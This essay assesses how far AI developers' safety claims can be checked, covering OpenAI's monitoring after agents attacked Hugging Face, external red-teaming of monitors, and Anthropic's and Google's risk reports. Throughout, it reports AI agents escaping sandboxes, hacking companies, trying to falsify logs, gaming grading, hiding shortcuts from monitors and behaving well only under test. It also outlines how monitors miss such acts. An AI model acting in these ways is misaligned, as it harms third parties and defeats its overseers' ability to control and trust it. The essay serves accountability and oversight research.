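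The claim about monitoring fits the chronology. By the afternoon of 8 July, agents had reached the internet and were exchanging messages. They first read Hugging Face's internal data early on 11 July. A monitor with access to their reasoning could have flagged plenty of activity in between. But OpenAI made this estimate after it had revised its monitoring and knew what the attack looked like. An incident of a different kind would be a better test.

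Staff also have to act on an alarm. When an alert led staff to the agents' message board in June, they let the run continue. OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Somebody with access to the logs could count how often this happens, so this commitment, at least, could be shown to have failed.

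Some evidence comes from live use. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to OpenAI's account of an agent that reached an outside chatbot without permission. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and staff stopped the run two and a half hours after that. This is stronger evidence than a replay because nobody knew beforehand what the agent would do. The response was slower than planned under the new procedure, but an equally slow response in July would still have been in time if it had stopped the whole test.

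### What outsiders found when they tested the monitoring

METR had warned about agents inside AI companies before the attack. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined how agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape their developers' control. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), an online digest of the study, the main finding was that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without the company's authorisation. The digest also reports that monitors caught more than 80% of the misbehaviour in artificial scenarios.

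That is a useful catch rate, but it comes from staged misbehaviour and applies only to work that a monitor examines. If a monitor catches 80% of the misbehaviour in the work it examines, and examines half of what agents do, it catches 40% overall. It catches nothing if nobody has switched it on. Two months after METR published its findings, OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face during a test in which monitoring had not been switched on.

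*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise that began on 21 July, the day OpenAI acknowledged its role in the attack. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research studied how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored and whether agents could in principle disable or subvert the monitor. They read OpenAI's code and the monitor's instructions, interviewed about a dozen staff and wrote a 61-page internal report. They found several weaknesses that OpenAI had not known about.

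Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) adds that OpenAI told METR it had since patched all the gaps that affected its production safeguards. METR has not evaluated this claim. The exercise covered the system only up to and including 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding that system. OpenAI's claim about what the present system would have caught therefore remains unchecked. OpenAI deserves credit for allowing outsiders to examine its monitoring, and repeating the exercise on the new system would resolve much of the remaining uncertainty.

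Even a good catch rate might not last, because a rate measured on agents that seldom hide anything is weak evidence of how well monitors would catch agents that do. Rein points out that recent incidents were fairly easy to notice because the agents left so much evidence in their reasoning and in the logs. Rein therefore wants developers to protect the software that records agents' behaviour as carefully as any other critical security system. Agents' attempts in July to falsify the records of their own actions are a reason to take this recommendation seriously, although OpenAI saw no attempt that affected the logs its graders and monitors read.

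### Anthropic's claim that the risk was low

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues more broadly that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment (their pursuit of aims their developers did not intend) is low. The previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the independent blog rud.is. By raising its own risk rating, Anthropic at least did not redefine a failure as a pass.

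The argument resembles a safety case and is divided into eight claims, so a critic can see which ones the conclusion depends on most. In one, Anthropic says it is very unlikely that a model has severe misalignment running through all of its behaviour without Anthropic knowing. In another, it candidly concedes that if such misalignment did exist, its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The low risk rating therefore depends heavily on the misalignment being absent or on the models being too weak to do much with it.

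Anthropic has four lines of evidence against hidden misalignment in its current models: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their alignment. It says each line makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and concludes that overall it is "very unlikely". The four lines together can support this stronger conclusion only if they do not share a flaw.

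Suppose an observer starts at even odds that a model is misaligned and has four lines of evidence to check. A well-aligned model would always pass each one, and a misaligned model would pass each a third of the time. If the four are independent, a model that passes all of them has about a 1% chance of being misaligned. If there is a one-in-five chance of a common flaw that would let a misaligned model pass all four, that figure rises to about 17%. One possible flaw is that models behave well because they recognise a test, and Anthropic lists among its limitations that this may be more common than it believes.

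METR reviewed the argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. If the methods would have missed it, the claim fails the test of whether any result would count against it, even if the risk was in fact low.

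Jurkovic and colleagues read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Readers of the public version would have formed too favourable a view of this safeguard, even if every sentence they read was true. The review was fairly light and relied only on the internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing.

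METR and Anthropic therefore agreed on the rating but gave different reasons for it. The difference matters because limited capability is not a safeguard. It would disappear if Anthropic trained a better model, even if nobody at the company did anything wrong.

### How long an argument from limited ability lasts

In February, Anthropic also argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found this conclusion inadequately supported because it rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Six months later, Anthropic rated the risk as low. According to rud.is, it was less confident than before because the models had become too capable for its best tests.

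METR examined the August claim with much more access to private data in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. At that pace, a safety argument that relies on models' limited abilities holds for about six months where it would once have held for a year.

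Outsiders can only partly check this estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. That is a respectable reason, and METR could still publish its main conclusions, but other researchers cannot tell whether they would have reached the same conclusions.

Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, "based on what we expect from future models". It added that it had not observed such acceleration from its current models. The August report also records that Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated AI research since the previous report. The company declared within three months that it had reached the threshold, which makes it less likely that it changed the threshold to avoid reaching it.

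### The lapses Anthropic disclosed

The August report also disclosed cases where Anthropic's safeguards were missing or its rules had failed. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's commentary, lists several. In one, agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. In another, Anthropic trained a production model directly on misaligned behaviour. It had also exposed models' chains of thought to pressure from grading, which can make the reasoning less useful to a monitor.

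rud.is describes an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that are supposed to stop people from getting help with known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had not noticed it earlier, and it revised its past risk rating once it did. Any assurance about those classifiers during the eleven months would have been sincere and, to that extent, wrong. The Nimrod's safety case had the same defect when it listed fire equipment the aircraft did not carry. To rule this out, a developer has to check regularly that each safeguard is running, which is a different job from measuring how well it works.

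These disclosures show that we can't assume every listed safeguard is on. It would be unreasonable to treat the disclosures as evidence that Anthropic is less careful than companies that disclose nothing.

*AISN #79*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked companies from "supposedly secure internal environments". Anthropic told Congress in a letter that a misconfiguration explained its incidents better than "misaligned goals" did. This wording comes from a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces.

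A misconfiguration can explain how an agent escaped its sandbox, but not what the agent chose to do afterward. Blaming misconfiguration can also make it impossible to disprove the claim that the sandbox works, because any escape can be attributed to a setup mistake. To make the claim testable, Anthropic would have to say in advance how often it expects such mistakes and how its models will behave when one happens.

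According to Calvin, Anthropic later retreated from the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded, in Mowshowitz's summary, that it could have been handled better, but he defended the company's overall record, citing sacrifices such as strong safeguards against biological misuse. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that after the summer's incidents both Anthropic and OpenAI reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety. Slowing training puts a company at a disadvantage in a race, so it is better evidence of concern than a letter, but it doesn't show whether the models became safer.

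### Google's claims for Gemini 4 Argon

Google's evidence about Gemini 4 Argon is narrower. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) report that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in evaluations designed to tempt it, but that in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training. The sabotage claim easily passes one of the five tests, because a single act of sabotage would have counted against it.

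It is less clear how far the result about Argon's behaviour towards its monitors extends to real use. A clean record in 300 independent runs would still be compatible with sabotage in one run in 100, and a model that recognised the temptation as a test might behave well in all 300. Misconduct has also been reported outside tests, and Rein's list of recent cases of misalignment includes a Wall Street Journal report that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. That report does not contradict the Argon result, which does not cover behaviour towards other people's computers.

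Dragan and Popa also disclosed that Google had accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning during one training run. Afterwards, the share of the model's shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A company that wanted only to reassure readers would have left this out. The mistake also gives reason for caution about the other claim, because a monitor that relies on the model's reasoning would have had less evidence to use afterwards.

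Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers more ground, including cheating, loss of control and independent testing. In it, Google concludes that AI is not significantly accelerating AI research from end to end, because people remain involved even where some parts are automated. METR's experience with Anthropic suggests that such a conclusion needs to be rechecked often. METR's study of agents inside Google dates from February and March, months before Argon, so it cannot confirm Google's account of this model.

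### A release that OpenAI stopped

The most convincing evidence that a safeguard constrains a developer is a case in which the developer gave something up because of it. Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

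This claim holds up better than many of the others. The tests were in force before the release, a bad result counted as a failure, and OpenAI did not lower the standard to let the model through. The decision to shelve the model refutes the idea that the tests are only for show, though one case cannot establish how many bad models they would miss.

A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, may be safer, or OpenAI may have got better at producing models that pass its tests. Cotra, who helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, says it is hard to tell with alignment benchmarks in general whether a developer's training made a model safer or taught it to do well on the benchmark. Repeated attempts make the problem worse even if nobody trains on the tests. If an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing, and a developer tries five unsafe versions and releases the first that passes,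 the chance that one gets through is 41%. OpenAI could resolve much of this doubt by publishing the standard, both models' results and the number of versions it tried, and by letting outsiders run tests that its training staff had never seen.

Cotra complains more broadly that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can "cleanly verify" or disprove. The Astra decision comes closer than most, since it was a yes or no. The claims about monitoring and low risk would be easier to judge if each came with a number and a promise about what the company would do if the number proved wrong.

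On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

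"Many" doesn't tell us how many employees are worried, and worried employees have more reason than others to speak to a reporter. But these employees have seen models that outsiders have not, and their doubts fit the other evidence. OpenAI had just withheld a model because of its behaviour, and METR had attributed Anthropic's low risk mainly to its models' limited capabilities.

OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. This is consistent with the Astra decision but addresses only part of the concern, because release requirements do not protect anyone from a model before its release. The research model that led the attack on Hugging Face was never intended for release, so no release test would have stopped it. Anthropic addressed the concern more directly, replying that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company may slow down or hold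 back.

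## Who can check a safeguard claim, and what does a false one cost?

Nobody can punish a false safeguard claim until someone discovers it is false, and the company that made the claim holds most of the evidence. So far, outsiders have mostly seen that evidence by invitation. No law gave METR the right to enter OpenAI or Anthropic, and each company negotiated what its visitors could examine and publish.

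### The terms of access

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI in the summer on a single investigation, of the attack on Hugging Face. In October Anthropic began a more lasting arrangement, giving a METR team what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, as Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

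In November OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors" in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of the terms.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | METR at Anthropic, from October | Four assessors at OpenAI, from November |
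|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope? | OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions | Anthropic grants broad access | OpenAI agrees a topic with each assessor; for Transluce, it also decides on requests for more access |
| Who can redact or delay? | OpenAI could remove any non-public information | Anthropic can require redactions | OpenAI can request redactions and delays |
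| Who pays? | No fee, but about $400,000 of free model use | METR takes no fee; Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers its computing costs |

The right to redact can matter almost as much as a veto. In the November assessment of AI-accelerated research, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is most of what an evaluator learns inside a company. EconoTimes describes this power more narrowly, as covering certain sensitive findings. METR could at least publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so a reader can see roughly how much is missing.

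OpenAI's redactions in the summer also limited what readers could check. Wijk and colleagues gave the company a private report with more than 100 verbatim passages of agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version. The company also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

A more serious gap in Transluce's agreement is that its staff may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. They will have access to at least one such model for six weeks from early December. The research model that led the attack on Hugging Face was internal. Under these terms, Transluce could find that a similar model was dangerous and be unable to tell the public. The full findings will still go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

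The other agreements cover more of what the summer investigation left out. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misaligned behaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed, and will choose its own priorities within that run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for attempts by models to subvert the controls on them. One of the claims the team will test is that training gave models no incentive to do so. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Goodfire's findings, by contrast, are mainly for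 OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz likens its role to contract work.

None of this is the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

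The terms are still better than they were a year earlier. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), assessors at that time needed the company's written approval before publishing, and a sample contract made its own terms confidential. Transluce and Apollo can now describe the conditions they work under and say when a redaction weakened their conclusions. OpenAI is not allowed to ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

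### Guests and investigators

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR relies on strong working relationships with developers, and that they knew their conduct might discourage companies from inviting outsiders into future investigations. They say these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions, and they contradicted OpenAI about the motive for the attack. Such pressure is more likely to lead to a softer phrase or an omitted criticism than to a false statement, and readers are less likely to notice either one.

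*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. The essay also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that METR works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Rules for accountants would probably disqualify an auditor in that position. METR has removed the most obvious conflict of interest, since it is funded by donations and, as its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states, accepts no payment for its risk assessments. But METR needs access to these companies, and it may fear losing that access more than it would fear losing a fee.

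Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The most important difference is that an AI company can dismiss its evaluators, while a bank has no such power over its supervisors. Critics of the Hugging Face investigation prefer the model of an accident investigator such as the US National Transportation Safety Board. The board can compel companies to hand over documents and decide what to investigate. It relies on manufacturers' engineers, who know the aircraft best, but it writes its own conclusions about the cause. It cannot punish anyone, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to hide things from it. An investigator with those powers could have examined how OpenAI trained the research model and what its agents did inside the company's own network.

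Cotra gives a reason to expect less from such powers. Auditors check a company against accepted standards, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Legal authority would not supply those methods. But many of the disputed claims are simpler. An investigator who could demand the records would not need new methods to find out whether a monitor was running, how many versions of a model a developer tested before one passed, or what a redacted passage contained.

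### Whether employees can contradict the company

Employees know things that no visitor would think to ask about. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reports both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job.

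An outsider would have to see the communications to decide who is right. A company can have good reasons to discipline someone who mishandles secrets, even if that person's safety concerns are sound. But the effect on other employees may be much the same whoever is right. Anyone unsure what OpenAI permits has a reason to tell an evaluator less, and the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Because they are interested parties, this is weak evidence that it happened, but better evidence that at least some insiders believe it is risky to contradict the company.

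OpenAI's later agreements make the limits clearer but don't loosen them. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo, NPR reports, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Such an employee therefore cannot tell Apollo privately that a safeguard doesn't work. Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects readers from rumours, but it also gives OpenAI a say over testimony against it, although Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

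California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) protects some of these employees. It bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a serious danger or a breach of the Act to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with power to act. The list does not include outside evaluators, so a researcher who took the same concern to METR would need some other legal protection.

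### What the law forbids

Since January 2026, SB 53 has also barred developers of the most powerful models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. The largest developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and may not mislead people about whether they do. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

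The Act probably wouldn't cover most of the doubtful claims in earlier sections. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A false claim that a coding agent rarely tampers with tests would usually fall outside that definition. The Act also exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic apparently believed that its weapons classifiers were working during the eleven months when they had a gap, so a court would have to decide whether it was reasonable not to have checked.

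Vague claims are even safer for developers. A court could establish whether a monitor caught 76 of 100 planted cheats, but it would struggle to decide whether safeguards were "robust". A rule against false statements can therefore penalise developers that give specific figures while sparing those that make vague claims. The duty to publish a framework partly offsets this by requiring developers to put some of their procedures in writing.

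The fine is tiny for companies of this size. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $1 million about every eight minutes. Lawsuits from investors could cost a company more. If it sells shares to the public, US securities law lets buyers sue it over a material false statement in its registration document, even if nobody meant to deceive them. SB 53's exemption for good faith would not help in such a suit.

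The European Union can impose much larger penalties. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, 3% of annual turnover would be about $2 billion. The AI Act also allows the Commission to fine providers for giving it misleading information or refusing it access to a model.

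The Commission has not yet used these powers against Anthropic or OpenAI. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, via Reuters, that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month, after they disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) adds that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such tests outside the Act.

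The Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased model. But the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available to the public. The Act also requires providers of the most capable models to address risks from their development as well as their use. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could check claims about products but not about the internal tests where the worst known failure occurred.

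State attorneys general have separate authority over OpenAI through their review of its restructuring. Under a 2025 agreement with California, the Foundation kept control of the company and had to appoint a second director with no seat on the company's board. It did so in September 2026, but nine of its 11 directors still sit on both boards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page sharply critical of the company. The committee that will receive Transluce's unredacted findings is part of the Foundation's board, so the committee's independence depends heavily on which directors serve on it.

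Members of Congress have made three major proposals, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, but that requirement would not have applied to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to providing the powers that METR lacks, because it would put government evaluators inside the companies. It would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, as OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face.

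### What customers pay for

Customers want an agent that keeps working on a hard problem, divides it among subagents and finishes quickly, and all three traits contributed to the failures in July. Customers do not want the agent to cheat, but they may reward cheating if they cannot see it. Suppose one agent reports that it has finished 90 of 100 tasks, having cheated on ten. Another finishes 82 honestly and explains why it could not do the rest. The second has done more real work, but a customer who cannot detect the cheating will prefer the first, and so will a developer that ranks its models by tasks completed. If checking were easy enough for customers to do routinely, the honest agent would have the advantage.

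Even if customers checked safeguard claims more carefully, this would not protect anyone else, because a customer whose software works has little commercial reason to ask whether the agent broke into another company's server along the way. Making developers liable to third parties would shift the cost of such break-ins to the developers, who can do something about them.

Delay is also expensive. Fortune reports that Anthropic has about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, and many of those payments will be due whether or not a model is ready. A developer that publishes its lapses also gives material to critics, competitors and regulators, while one that publishes nothing may look more careful. Requiring every developer to report serious incidents would reduce this disadvantage of candour. SB 53 includes such a requirement, but it mostly covers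 incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic harm.

Companies do sometimes accept these costs. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning after the summer's incidents. Rivalry can even lead companies to accept more scrutiny. According to Mowshowitz, Altman made his promise about evaluators in response to Anthropic's, when the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed the public. Two months later OpenAI offered less than he had promised, and no regulator could enforce the promise.

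The commercial pressure is structural in that no company can remove it alone, because a developer that slows down may lose customers to one that does not. An agreement or law binding all developers would change that, but each would need to know that the others were complying. Amodei, quoted by SE Gyges, calls embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments" (promises to slow development). For now, the public evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic slowed their training comes from the companies themselves. METR's team at Anthropic may be able to check Anthropic's claim, if the company lets them publish enough to show whether it slowed its training.
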